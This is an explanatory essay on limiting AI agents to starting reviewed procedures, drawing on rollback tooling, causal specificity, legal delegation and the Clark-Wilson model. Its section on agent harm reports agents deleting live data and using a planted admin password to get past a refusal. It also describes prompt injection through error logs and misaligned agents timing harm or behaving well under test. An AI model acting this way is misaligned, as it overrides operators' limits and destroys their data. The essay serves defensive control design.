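# Separating the power to start an action from the power to choose what it does

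## Starting an action and deciding what it does

Permission to act has two parts, which an organisation can grant separately. Invocation is starting a procedure. Content is everything that determines what the procedure does: its steps, targets, amounts and mode. A train passenger who pulls the emergency handle controls only invocation, because the railway's engineers had already decided how hard the train would brake. Companies that connect AI agents to working databases and servers now have to decide how much of each power to give them. Giving an agent only invocation is attractive because it limits harm without relying on the agent's judgement or intentions.

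An AI agent is a language model connected to other software and given a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) lists its parts as a model, tools, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) and an objective, and says the agent chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. The model itself can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments (the values the function should work on). Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the surrounding system holds the credentials and the functions' code, executes the call and may pass the result back to the model.

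Ordinary software therefore sits between the model's request and its effect, and whoever runs that software can decide which functions exist and which arguments the model may supply. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that permission should be decided at this point for each action, instead of through one broad credential issued at the start of the job.

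### Four permissions over one pipeline

Suppose a company runs a web service and wants an AI agent to watch it at night. The company's release pipeline automatically builds and tests each new version of the software, then installs it on the servers. New versions sometimes fail, so an engineer has written a procedure called "roll back to the previous version". A colleague has read it, tried it out and approved it. It is therefore a reviewed procedure, a fixed sequence of steps that someone other than the agent has examined and approved before use.

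Engineers could begin by giving the agent a single rollback tool that takes no arguments, so the agent's tool call consists of only the tool's name. The agent decides whether and when to roll back, and the engineers have already decided everything else. This is invocation-only authority, which is permission to start one reviewed procedure that has no parameters for the agent to fill in. A parameter is a part of the procedure that its writers leave blank for someone to fill in each time the procedure starts.

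Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, has a rollback command that comes close to such a button. According to its reference page, *kubectl rollout undo*, the command returns to the last revision unless the caller specifies another. But the caller still has to name the application and can add options, including one that names a different user to act as. An agent that can use the command freely therefore has much more power than a button would give it. To give the agent invocation-only authority, the engineers would have to wrap the command in a tool that fixes the application and the options in advance.

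Suppose the company adds two buttons, one that restarts the current version and one that pauses the release so that further updates have no effect. The agent now has menu authority, which is permission to choose which of several reviewed procedures to start, without setting any parameters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this type of agent an "action-selector". Its example is a customer-service chatbot whose only actions are fetching a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to one of two settings pages.

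A menu of procedures can give an agent more power than the procedures would separately, because running one can change what the next one does. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Deployments*, nobody can roll back a paused application until someone resumes it. An agent that can roll back, restart and pause an application, but not resume it, can therefore disable rollback by pausing. A reviewer who examined each procedure separately could approve all three and miss this.

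Next, the company lets the agent choose which version to go back to. The agent now has parameter authority, which is permission to start a reviewed procedure and fill in some of its parameters. The steps are still the ones the colleague approved, but the agent may choose a version that nobody had in mind at the time, such as a release from last winter with a security hole that later releases fixed.

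Last, the company lets the agent write the rollback script. This gives the agent authoring authority, which is permission to write or change the procedure. The word "rollback" now describes only the script's intended purpose, because the script can do anything its credentials allow, including deleting the old versions. An agent with a shell, the command line through which people type instructions to a computer, has authoring authority regardless of its official role. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that got the location of a user's home directory wrong and ran a command that deleted the directory. The paper also notes that a rule requiring approval can flag an unapproved shell command, but not the separate items that the command deleted.

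To state exactly how the number of possible outcomes grows, let *s* be the state of the system and the world when a procedure runs. Let *p*(*s*) be what follows when procedure *p* runs in that state, and let *p*₀(*s*) be what follows when the agent does nothing. The numbers below are for an agent that can name any of ten old versions, the number Kubernetes keeps by default.

| Authority | Outcomes open to the agent in state *s* | At most, in the example |
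|---|---|---|
| Invocation-only | *p*₀(*s*) and *p*(*s*) | 2 |
| Menu | *p*₀(*s*), *p*₁(*s*), …, *p*ₙ(*s*) | 4 |
| Parameter | *p*₀(*s*), and *p*(*v*, *s*) for every permitted value *v* | 11 |
| Authoring | *p*₀(*s*), and *q*(*s*) for every script *q* that the credentials can run | no practical limit |

Each figure covers a single decision, and each added parameter multiplies the choices. If the agent could also pick one of five server regions, the 11 would become 51. Neither the menu nor the parameter includes the other's options, so an agent that may name a version still cannot restart or pause anything. The number of outcomes is also a poor measure of danger. A single button that wipes the customer database gives invocation-only authority, but giving an agent that button is far worse than letting it choose among ten harmless versions.

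Every row includes *s* because no reviewer can fix the state in advance. Even "the previous version" refers to different releases at different times. After a rollback replaces a faulty release, the faulty release becomes the previous version, so pressing the same button again brings it back.

A working system can belong to two of these grades at once. Google's AI Operator, an agent that answers alerts from the company's production servers, has menu authority because it chooses a remedy from a curated registry of tools, such as one that drains traffic away from a failing site. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues stress in *AI in SRE* that it does not execute scripts directly. Although a separate control program called Actus supplies "the necessary parameters", Google's tests of the agent count a proposed rollback as correct only if the agent's output gives the exact program and version.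 The agent therefore evidently has some control over the version, which gives it some parameter authority as well.

### Why an overseer would grant less

Narrowing an agent's permissions takes deliberate work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the agents picked a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

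Instructing an agent not to do something is a weak substitute for denying it permission. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises three incidents in which coding agents deleted live data. In February 2026, one agent was moving infrastructure for the training site DataTalks.Club when it ran a "destroy" command against an out-of-date record of what existed. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots, and the data was restored a day later only because Amazon's support staff held another copy. In all three incidents, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and recovery came from a layer that the agent could not reach. An agent that could only start reviewed migration steps could not have issued the "destroy" command unless a reviewer had approved it as one of the steps.

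Testing the agent beforehand is not enough either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If a model can tell when people are testing it, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its goals. A rollback procedure is easier to review because its text is fixed and the reviewer can run it as often as necessary. One review also covers many starts, whereas if an agent writes a new script each night, someone has to review a new script each night. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people end up approving unsafe actions.

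This separation makes agents less useful. If the previous version has the same fault as the current one, an agent that can only trigger a rollback has to alert someone instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile. The loss grows as agents improve, because a better agent would have written a better script.

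### Three reasons an agent may do harm

How much this separation protects the company depends on whether the agent goes wrong because of a mistake, a prompt injection, or misalignment.

A mistake is harm that the agent did not know it would cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events and found 92 failures without any attacker, 87 of which had consequences for a real person or organisation. They warn that the records reflect what people choose to disclose, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

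Fixing what an action does helps most when the agent makes mistakes but doesn't intend harm. An agent that can only start a fixed action cannot mistype a version number or delete the wrong directory, though it can still start the action unnecessarily or fail to start it when needed. Because the agent isn't trying to choose the most harmful moment, its record in ordinary use is a fair guide to how much damage to expect. However, it is probably more likely to get confused during an unusual incident, when an unnecessary rollback may also do more harm.

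Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make the agent act for the attacker. Someone who can get a sentence into the web service's error logs can give instructions to the agent that reads them at night. If the agent writes scripts, the attacker can in effect write them too. If the agent chooses which version to use, the attacker can ask for the one with a known vulnerability. If the agent can only trigger a rollback, the attacker can only cause a rollback and have some influence over its timing.

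An experiment by Kaya and colleagues shows why the choice of target matters. They gave small language models ordinary database chores, including summarising support notes, and hid an instruction in one of the notes. In one arm, they applied least-privilege settings from the database makers' documentation. On most systems, these settings blocked commands that remove whole tables but still let the agent delete individual records. On four systems (PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse), the loss of original records hardly changed, and between a third and a little over half of it came from deletions called for in the hidden instruction. The agents wrote their own database statements, so they had authoring authority within the limits set by these settings, which did not restrict which records they could delete.

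Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call their action-selector agents immune to prompt injection. To achieve this, they block all feedback from the selected actions to the model and add a further step to handle hostile text in the user's own request. An agent on night duty cannot have the same immunity, because it must read the logs to know whether a rollback is due. The single button limits an attacker to triggering a rollback, but the attacker could still trigger one when none is due.

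Misalignment is the hardest of the three to guard against. Shah and colleagues use the word for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its overseers would reject, and it may choose when to act on them. Its ordinary record is then no guide to what it will do. It could make sound decisions for a thousand nights and press the button on the one night when returning to the previous version would remove an urgent security fix.

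Such an agent also has a motive to look for ways around its permission. In the database experiment, Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents working under the restricted settings found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Most of these agents had just been refused and were trying to make a change that their own account could not make, so the result is not evidence of bad goals. But it does mean that an agent's real grade of authority depends on everything it can reach, which may include more than the button in the design document.

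Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned system as computer security treats an untrusted insider. They count access control among the measures meant to prevent severe harm even if training has failed to give the system acceptable goals. Invocation-only authority, which permits an agent only to start reviewed procedures, is about the strictest access control that still lets it act. Overseers could rely on it to limit harm whatever the agent's goals only if they knew how much harm one start could do at the worst moment and how much many starts could do together.

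## How to tell a switch from a dial

The four permissions in the rollback example differ in how many outcomes the agent can bring about. Counting outcomes works for a single decision by a single agent, but it can't show how control is divided between two parties who both contribute to a result, as the engineers and the agent do in every rollback. Philosophers of biology faced the same problem when they asked whether genes control an organism's development more than other causes do. They proposed a measure of how finely a cause controls its effect.

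The philosopher James Woodward illustrated the difference in 2010 with a radio. A listener who wants to hear the news has to switch the radio on and tune it to the right station. Under a definition of Woodward's that Stegmann (2014) quotes in *Causal control and genetic causation*, one thing causes another if, in some circumstances, changing only the first would change the second or its probability. The switch and the dial are therefore both causes of what the listener hears. But the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects the station. Woodward calls a cause specific to the extent that its different states lead to different effects and together produce most of the possible effects, so the dial is a much more specific cause than the switch.

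Cells contain similar pairs of causes. When a cell copies its DNA, an enzyme called a polymerase builds a new strand from chemical units called bases, using the old strand as a template. Stegmann explains that each of the four kinds of base in the old strand leads to a different base in the new one, whereas the enzyme's presence only affects whether a base joins the strand at all. Copying needs both, but the enzyme works like the switch and the old strand like the dial.

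### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) turned Woodward's idea into a number in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. They used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages. If C is the cause and E is the effect, the specificity of C for E is

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C means that someone sets the cause from outside instead of only observing it. This matters because two things can vary together even when neither controls the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

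H(E) is the entropy of the effect, which is the uncertainty about it before anyone learns how the cause was set. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone learns the cause's setting. The difference, H(E) − H(E | Ĉ), is the mutual information I(Ĉ; E), the amount of uncertainty about the effect that knowing the setting removes.

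Calcott (2017) works through the radio example in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*. Suppose the radio has eight stations, the listener chooses each equally often, and the radio is on half the time. Silence then has a probability of 1/2 and each station 1/16, so the uncertainty about the sound is ½ × 1 + 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.5 bits.

Learning that the switch is on leaves eight possible stations, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, while learning that it is off leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits, so the switch carries 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit. Someone who learns only the dial's position knows which station would play but not whether the radio is on, which leaves 1 bit. The dial therefore carries 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits on average, with 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off.

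The dial's information advantage over the switch depends on the number of stations. With four stations, both carry the same amount. Each doubling of the number of stations adds half a bit to the dial but nothing to the switch, which can carry at most 1 bit.

The result also depends on how often the radio is on. If it is on only 1% of the time, silence is nearly always the right guess, and the total uncertainty about the sound falls to about 0.11 bits. The switch carries about 0.08 bits of this and the dial 0.03, even though the radio's wiring is unchanged and the dial still carries 3 bits whenever the radio is on. With eight stations, the switch scores higher than the dial when the radio is on less than about 29% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues accept this dependence and state that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability for each of its states.

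This is a serious limitation for an overseer of AI agents, because a misaligned agent can change its habits. If an agent rolls back the software on one night in a hundred, its button scores about 0.08 bits a night, but only while the agent keeps to that rate. The overseer would do better to use the largest value that any set of probabilities could produce, which information theorists call the capacity and which doesn't depend on what the agent has done before. If each choice reliably leads to its own outcome, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. The capacity is then 1 bit for the single rollback button, 2 bits for the menu of three buttons (or doing nothing), and about 3.5 bits for the choice of ten versions (or doing nothing).

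### What to hold fixed

The dial scores 1.5 bits or 3 bits, depending on the comparison. The 1.5 comes from what Calcott calls a "competitive" comparison. The analyst measures how much each cause controls the sound, averaging over the settings of the other, and ranks the cause with the higher score first. The 3 comes from a "hierarchical" comparison, in which the analyst treats the switch as background, holds it at "on" and measures how much the dial controls the sound.

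In the hierarchical comparison, the dial selects a station, while the switch determines whether each dial position gives its own station or every position gives silence. Choosing between these two relationships of dial to sound counts as 1 bit.

We can also hold the dial fixed. If a parent tunes a radio to the news and locks the dial, a child with access to the switch can choose only between the news and silence. Similarly, an agent with a single rollback button can choose only whether to roll back. Calcott concedes that nothing about the radio determines which cause belongs in the background, since people can tune a radio before or after turning it on.

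To find a case with a clearer answer, Calcott simulated a simple model of how an embryo develops. A ball enters a box through one of two slots, bounces off pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slot represents a chemical signal to a cell, the pins represent the genes, and the bucket represents the type of tissue the cell becomes. Calcott's program computed where the ball would land for each of 3,306,664 arrangements of pins.

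In a head-to-head comparison, the choice of slot had about 0.67 bits of control over which bucket the ball landed in, while the arrangement of pins had about 0.26. By this measure, the person who drops the ball has more control than the person who placed the pins. But when Calcott measured how much the pins control which slot leads to which bucket, the result was about 8.2 bits, slightly more than a radio dial with 256 stations would score.

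Calcott treats the pins as background because genes stay the same while an embryo develops, whereas signals differ from cell to cell. A reviewed procedure belongs in the background for a similar reason. The engineers settle its steps before the agent starts work, and the agent then acts many times without being able to change them. This reason doesn't apply to an agent with authoring authority, which can change the steps as well as start the procedure.

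Four of Calcott's arrangements also show why a score in bits is not enough to identify a reliable switch.

| Arrangement of pins | Left slot leads to | Right slot leads to | Control by the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funnel | Bucket 3 | Bucket 3 | 0 bits |
| Evenly spaced | Any bucket, more often those on the left | Any bucket, more often those on the right | About 0.18 bits |
| Divided in the middle | Bucket 1 or 2, with equal chances | Bucket 3 or 4, with equal chances | 1 bit |
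| Two funnels | Bucket 2 | Bucket 3 | 1 bit |

The last two arrangements have the same score, but only the two funnels let someone know exactly where the ball will land. Calcott calls this property precision, meaning that knowing the cause's setting leaves no uncertainty about the effect. A rollback script that restored either of the last two versions at random would resemble the divided box. The agent would have very little control, but so would the engineers, and no reviewer should approve the script. Evenly spaced pins give the slot a low score for the same bad reason, because chance decides most of the result.

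Bourrat (2019) objects in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* that Calcott overlooked another kind of specificity in Woodward's work, which is how close the relation between a cause and its effect is to one-to-one. Bourrat argues that a competitive comparison can distinguish a trigger from a cause that supplies instructions if it uses both this measure and mutual information.

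In reply, Calcott's *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* argues that the two measures should stay separate because one can be high while the other is low. DNA, for example, has an enormous number of possible sequences, but some of them produce the same product. Keeping the measures separate suits questions of authority better. If the rollback tool had a comment field that the procedure ignored, the agent could type millions of comments. Its inputs would then be far from one-to-one with the outcomes, but the field would give it no more power over the servers.

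### Why it happened now and why it happened this way

Suppose the rollback agent presses its button at 2:10 one morning and the servers lose an urgent security fix. An engineer investigating the incident would ask why the rollback happened at 2:10 and why it removed the fix. The rollback happened then because the agent pressed the button, and it removed the fix because other engineers had defined the procedure as a return to the previous version, which did not contain the fix.

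Dretske (2004) distinguishes the two kinds of cause in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. A triggering cause is an event or condition that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is an event that makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the heater, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's earlier work connecting the thermostat to the heater. If the electrician had connected the thermostat to a fan instead, the same drop would have started the fan.

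Calling a cause a trigger describes the part it plays, whereas bits measure how finely it controls its effect. A trigger can therefore be either a switch or a dial. In reply to Bourrat, Calcott discusses molecules that set off the growth of nerve fibres. Biologists ask whether such a molecule only permits growth or also steers the fibre in a particular direction, and it is a trigger in either case. Likewise, a tool call can start a rollback and also specify which version to restore. So an engineer who says that an agent "only triggers" the rollback has not yet shown that the agent's authority is narrow.

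An agent can also become a structuring cause without writing any code. If it pauses a release and this disables rollback, a person who presses the rollback button an hour later triggers the attempt, but the agent's pause explains why it fails.

Stegmann's account of control deals with whole sequences. In a music box, each note depends on a peg on the rotating cylinder, not on the note before it. Stegmann argues that the pegs control the tune in the sense that they determine every step from outside the sequence. Early computers such as the Harvard Mark I worked similarly, taking each operation from a punched paper tape. Someone who winds a music box starts the tune without affecting its notes. An agent that starts one long reviewed procedure is like the person winding the box. An agent that chooses among short procedures one after another is more like the cylinder, because it decides the order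 of the steps.

### Bringing a law into force

Courts have had to draw a similar line between legislatures and officials. When a legislature writes a law and lets someone else decide when it takes effect, it separates the power to choose what the law says from the power to invoke it. People harmed by such laws have argued that the power to bring a law into force is itself a power to make law.

The United States Supreme Court considered this argument in 1813, in the case of the brig *Aurora*. Congress had banned trade with Britain and France in 1809, and the ban had expired. Under an 1810 act, if one country stopped violating America's neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the second country. The President was to declare by proclamation that a country had stopped. President Madison declared that France had, the ban on British goods revived,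 and officials seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, which had come from Liverpool. The owner's lawyer argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The Court disagreed, and held that Congress could revive its own act conditionally as well as outright.

*Queen v Burah* (1878) involved a broader power. The legislature of British India had removed the Garo Hills from the ordinary courts and placed them under specially appointed officers. It also allowed the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal to extend all or any of the act's provisions to certain neighbouring hill districts. After he did so, an officer in one of those districts convicted a man named Burah of murder. The High Court in Calcutta held that the extension was an invalid exercise of lawmaking power. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for India, reversed that decision. It reasoned that the legislature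 had decided on the places, laws and powers, and had left the Lieutenant-Governor only limited discretion over putting them into effect. Lawyers call this conditional legislation. In the terms used for AI agents, the Lieutenant-Governor had menu authority, because he could choose among provisions and districts that the legislature had already approved.

The condition was more openly a matter of judgment in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The American Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. If the President considered an exporting country's taxes on American products "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he was to suspend free entry of these goods from that country for as long as he thought just. Congress had set the duties that would then apply, including three cents a pound on coffee. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, describing the President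 as an agent who ascertained and declared the event on which Congress's decision would take effect. Justice Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Fuller, disagreed on this point, arguing that deciding what was unequal and unreasonable went beyond ascertaining a fact and that Congress had handed over part of its power.

Their objection points to a real difference that counting outcomes misses. Suppose an official must close a road if, and only if, the river beside it rises above a marked level. Anyone who can read the marker knows what an honest official will do, so the official has no choice to make. If the official must instead close the road when conditions seem unsafe, two honest officials could look at the same river and decide differently. The road is either open or closed under both rules, but only the second gives the official a choice, worth up to 1 bit.

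Some conditions are hard to classify as a switch or a dial. In the *Aurora* case, whether France had "stopped" looked like a factual question, but it was partly a judgment about how much weight to give a French promise. The promise Madison relied on was conditionally worded, and France continued to seize American ships.

Many small judgments can also add up to a large choice. If twenty countries exported coffee and the President could suspend free entry for each one separately, he could choose among 2²⁰ trade policies, or just over a million. That is 20 bits of choice, even though Congress set every duty and each decision was a yes or a no. He would have more choice if he could also decide when each suspension began and how long it lasted.

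The Supreme Court eventually accepted a dial as well. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), it upheld a law that let the President raise or lower tariff rates by up to 50% to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court held that Congress could delegate this power if it gave him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The decision shifted attention from whether an official could choose a rule's content to whether Congress had set a standard for that choice.

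Companies that deploy AI agents face the same problem with conditions. If a release should be rolled back whenever more than 5% of requests have failed for ten minutes, a few lines of monitoring code can make the decision, and there is little reason to involve an agent. Companies want an agent for cases that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as a release that seems to be causing complaints that no error counter records. So an agent with invocation-only authority will usually have discretion over when to use it. A written standard helps people judge the agent's decisions afterwards, but it cannot make an agent with bad goals follow the standard.

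### The amount of choice and the amount of harm

None of these measures depends on how bad the outcomes are. An officer who can only launch a missile or leave it in its silo has at most 1 bit of choice, while a designer who can give a web page any of 16.7 million colours has 24 bits, even though the designer's worst likely result is an ugly page.

With realistic probabilities, the score can be even more misleading. If the officer has a one-in-a-million chance of launching the missile on a given day, the launch switch carries only about 0.00002 bits that day. The score is so low because a launch is unlikely, but that doesn't reduce the damage a launch would do.

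In biology, too, simple signals can have large effects. In 1924, Spemann and Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander egg, which developed into an embryo with two heads. As Calcott recounts, biologists first thought that the cluster had sent detailed instructions for building the extra head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build it and that the cluster had only started the process.

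Unlike a switch, a dial lets an agent choose a target. To delete one particular customer's record out of a million, an agent needs about 20 bits of choice. An agent with only a button that deletes the whole table cannot single out that customer, but it can still destroy the customer's record along with all the others. Removing parameters therefore protects against targeted harm only if the remaining fixed action is acceptable.

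To take harm into account, an overseer has to consider the outcomes themselves. Let *L*(*x*) be the harm that outcome *x* would do, and let *A* be the set of actions open to the agent, including doing nothing. If *a*(*s*) is what follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the worst harm the agent can do with one decision is

*W*(*A*, *s*) = the largest value of *L*(*a*(*s*)) for any action *a* in *A*

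Removing actions from *A* can never increase this value, which is a good reason to keep an agent's permissions narrow. But the value falls only if the overseer removes every action that would do the most harm. If an agent has one button that wipes the customer database and nine harmless ones, removing the harmless ones reduces its capacity from about 3.5 bits to 1 bit but doesn't change the worst outcome.

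## What review of a procedure has to establish

A reviewer has to establish that the actions a procedure leaves open to an agent are acceptable. Reading the procedure and trying it a few times shows what it usually does, but a manipulated or misaligned agent may start it in a situation that nobody tried. Accountants had long faced the same problem with dishonest clerks, and in 1987 two authors turned the accountants' solution into rules for computers.

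### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, who directed information security services at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, set out the rules in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Military computer systems of the time controlled which data each person could read or write, and anyone with permission to write an item could change it in any way. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses need to control which programs each person may run, and on which data. A clerk can then record a payment but can't type in a new cash balance.

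Constrained data, in Clark and Wilson's terms, are data the company needs to keep correct, such as account balances. Only reviewed procedures may change these data. Clark and Wilson call these transformation procedures, and they call the review certification. Another kind of procedure checks whether the data are in a valid state, much as an auditor balances the books. All other data, including whatever a user types, are unconstrained data.

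Each permission is a triple of a user, a procedure and a set of data, such as (Dana, transfer, customer accounts). Dana, a bank teller, can run the transfer procedure on customers' accounts but not on the bank's own reserves.

The model has nine rules. People have to judge whether a system meets the five certification rules, while the computer applies the four enforcement rules automatically.

| Rule | Requirement |
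|---|---|
| Certification 1 | The checking procedures really do confirm that the data are valid. |
| Certification 2 | Every procedure turns valid data into valid data. |
| Certification 3 | The list of triples keeps conflicting duties in different hands. |
| Certification 4 | Every procedure writes enough to a permanent log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| Certification 5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data handles every possible value correctly or rejects it. |
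| Enforcement 1 | Only certified procedures can change constrained data. |
| Enforcement 2 | Users can run only the triples on the list. |
| Enforcement 3 | The system confirms the identity of everyone who tries to run a procedure. |
| Enforcement 4 | Only someone with the power to certify can change the lists, and that person may not run what they certify. |

Clark and Wilson wanted to shift as much work as possible from certification to enforcement, because certification is complex and error-prone, and people have to repeat it after every change to a program.

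The last rule bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it. An employee who could do both could approve a transfer procedure that sends a few cents of each payment to a private account, and then run it repeatedly. Under the rule, this fraud takes two people. Clark and Wilson admit that the method fails if the two conspire. They suggest choosing at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators would work together only by chance.

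### A transfer between three accounts

Suppose a small bank has three customers. Ana has $500, Ben has $300 and Cara has $200. The bank can define valid balances using a rule from Young's lecture *The Clark-Wilson Model*: the day's opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the closing funds. Nobody deposits or withdraws anything today, so the balances must always add up to $1,000. The bank also doesn't allow negative balances.

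The transfer procedure takes a source account, a destination account and an amount. It works in four steps:

1. Stop if the amount is larger than the source balance.
2. Read both balances.
3. Write the source balance minus the amount.
4. Write the destination balance plus the amount.

A reviewer sends $100 from Ana to Ben, which leaves Ana with $400, Ben with $400 and Cara with $200. The reviewer then tries to send $600 from Cara, and the procedure stops. Both results are correct, so the reviewer approves the procedure.

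Suppose Dana enters Ana's account as both source and destination, with an amount of $100. The procedure reads Ana's balance of $500 twice. It writes $400 to her account and then overwrites that with $600. The bank's balances now total $1,100, so the procedure has created $100.

More ordinary tests would probably not have found this fault. In a bank with a million accounts, 10,000 tests on randomly chosen pairs of accounts have only about a 1% chance of including a transfer from an account to itself. Missing the fault would be a tolerable risk if the people starting transfers also chose accounts more or less at random, but someone who knows about it can trigger it on the first attempt.

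The procedure can also fail when two copies run at once. If Ana sends $100 to Ben and $100 to Cara at the same moment, both copies may read her balance as $500 and both write $400. Ben and Cara each gain $100, Ana loses only $100, and the total is again $1,100. In a footnote, Clark and Wilson require the system to run procedures one after another, or to produce the same result as if it had.

If the bank doesn't trust whoever starts the transfer, the reviewer has to show that it works in every case. Let *V* be the set of valid states and *u* whatever the user enters. As before, *s* is the starting state. The requirement is then

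for every *s* in *V* and every *u*, *p*(*u*, *s*) is also in *V*

A procedure that rejects an input leaves the state unchanged, so rejection always meets this requirement. "Every *s*" corresponds to the second certification rule and "every *u*" to the fifth.

Clark and Wilson explain how a guarantee about each run of a procedure extends to the whole system. An audit confirms that the data are valid at the start. Each procedure keeps them valid, so the next one also starts with valid data. The argument, which resembles mathematical induction, doesn't depend on who chose which procedures to run, in what order and on what inputs, so it holds even if the user is trying to do damage.

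However, the guarantee rules out only what the definition of "valid" excludes. Suppose the bank fixes the two faults above, and Dana then sends minus $100 from Ana to Ben. The amount is smaller than Ana's balance, so the procedure continues. Ana then has $600 and Ben has $200. The total is still $1,000 and no balance is negative, so the procedure meets the requirement even though it took $100 from Ben. To prevent this, the reviewer also has to require that only the source balance can fall. This condition restricts how balances change, so no description of valid balances can replace it.

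Removing the parameters removes *u* but not *s*. Suppose an agent has a single button that pays Ana's monthly rent of $100 to Ben. If the agent presses it five times in one evening, each resulting state is valid, but Ana has nothing left. The reviewer has to add "at most one rent payment a month" to the requirement, and the procedure has to check the log before it pays.

A reviewer can't detect some errors by examining the procedure alone. A correct procedure can act on the wrong target, as in 2022, when engineers at the software company Atlassian ran a deletion script on the wrong list of identifiers. Clark and Wilson point out that a computer usually can't observe the outside world. The accounts it keeps can balance even after it pays an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

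### Proving that every case works

A proof can cover every case, even when there are too many to test. For the transfer, let *a* be the source balance, *b* the destination balance and *x* the amount. If the accounts are different, their total after the transfer is (*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*), which equals *a* + *b* whatever the numbers are. If the accounts are the same, the balance changes from *a* to *a* + *x*, and the proof fails unless *x* is zero. Attempting the proof therefore reveals a fault that 10,000 random tests would probably have missed.

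Formal verification applies this method to real software. Someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the software must do. Another person, or a program, writes a proof that the software meets it, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. This used to take too much expert work for most software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code that took experts years to verify.

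AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started with fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

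The proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, far more than a person could usefully read. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One bug, in a library for reading structured text files called libexpat, let certain inputs cause writes past the end of a memory area.

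These results cover every raw input up to the size limit, so they meet part of Clark and Wilson's fifth certification rule on a scale that human reviewers could not have managed. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the main property is only that a program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The bank's faulty transfer could pass such a proof, because it ends normally after creating $100. The project sometimes went further. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

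The proofs cover 239 specified entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, so a program that uses a library differently may fall outside them. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't address faults like the two simultaneous transfers. And they rely on a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a family of processors less common than the x86 chips in most servers. That last gap is narrowing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of an x86 program on Linux.

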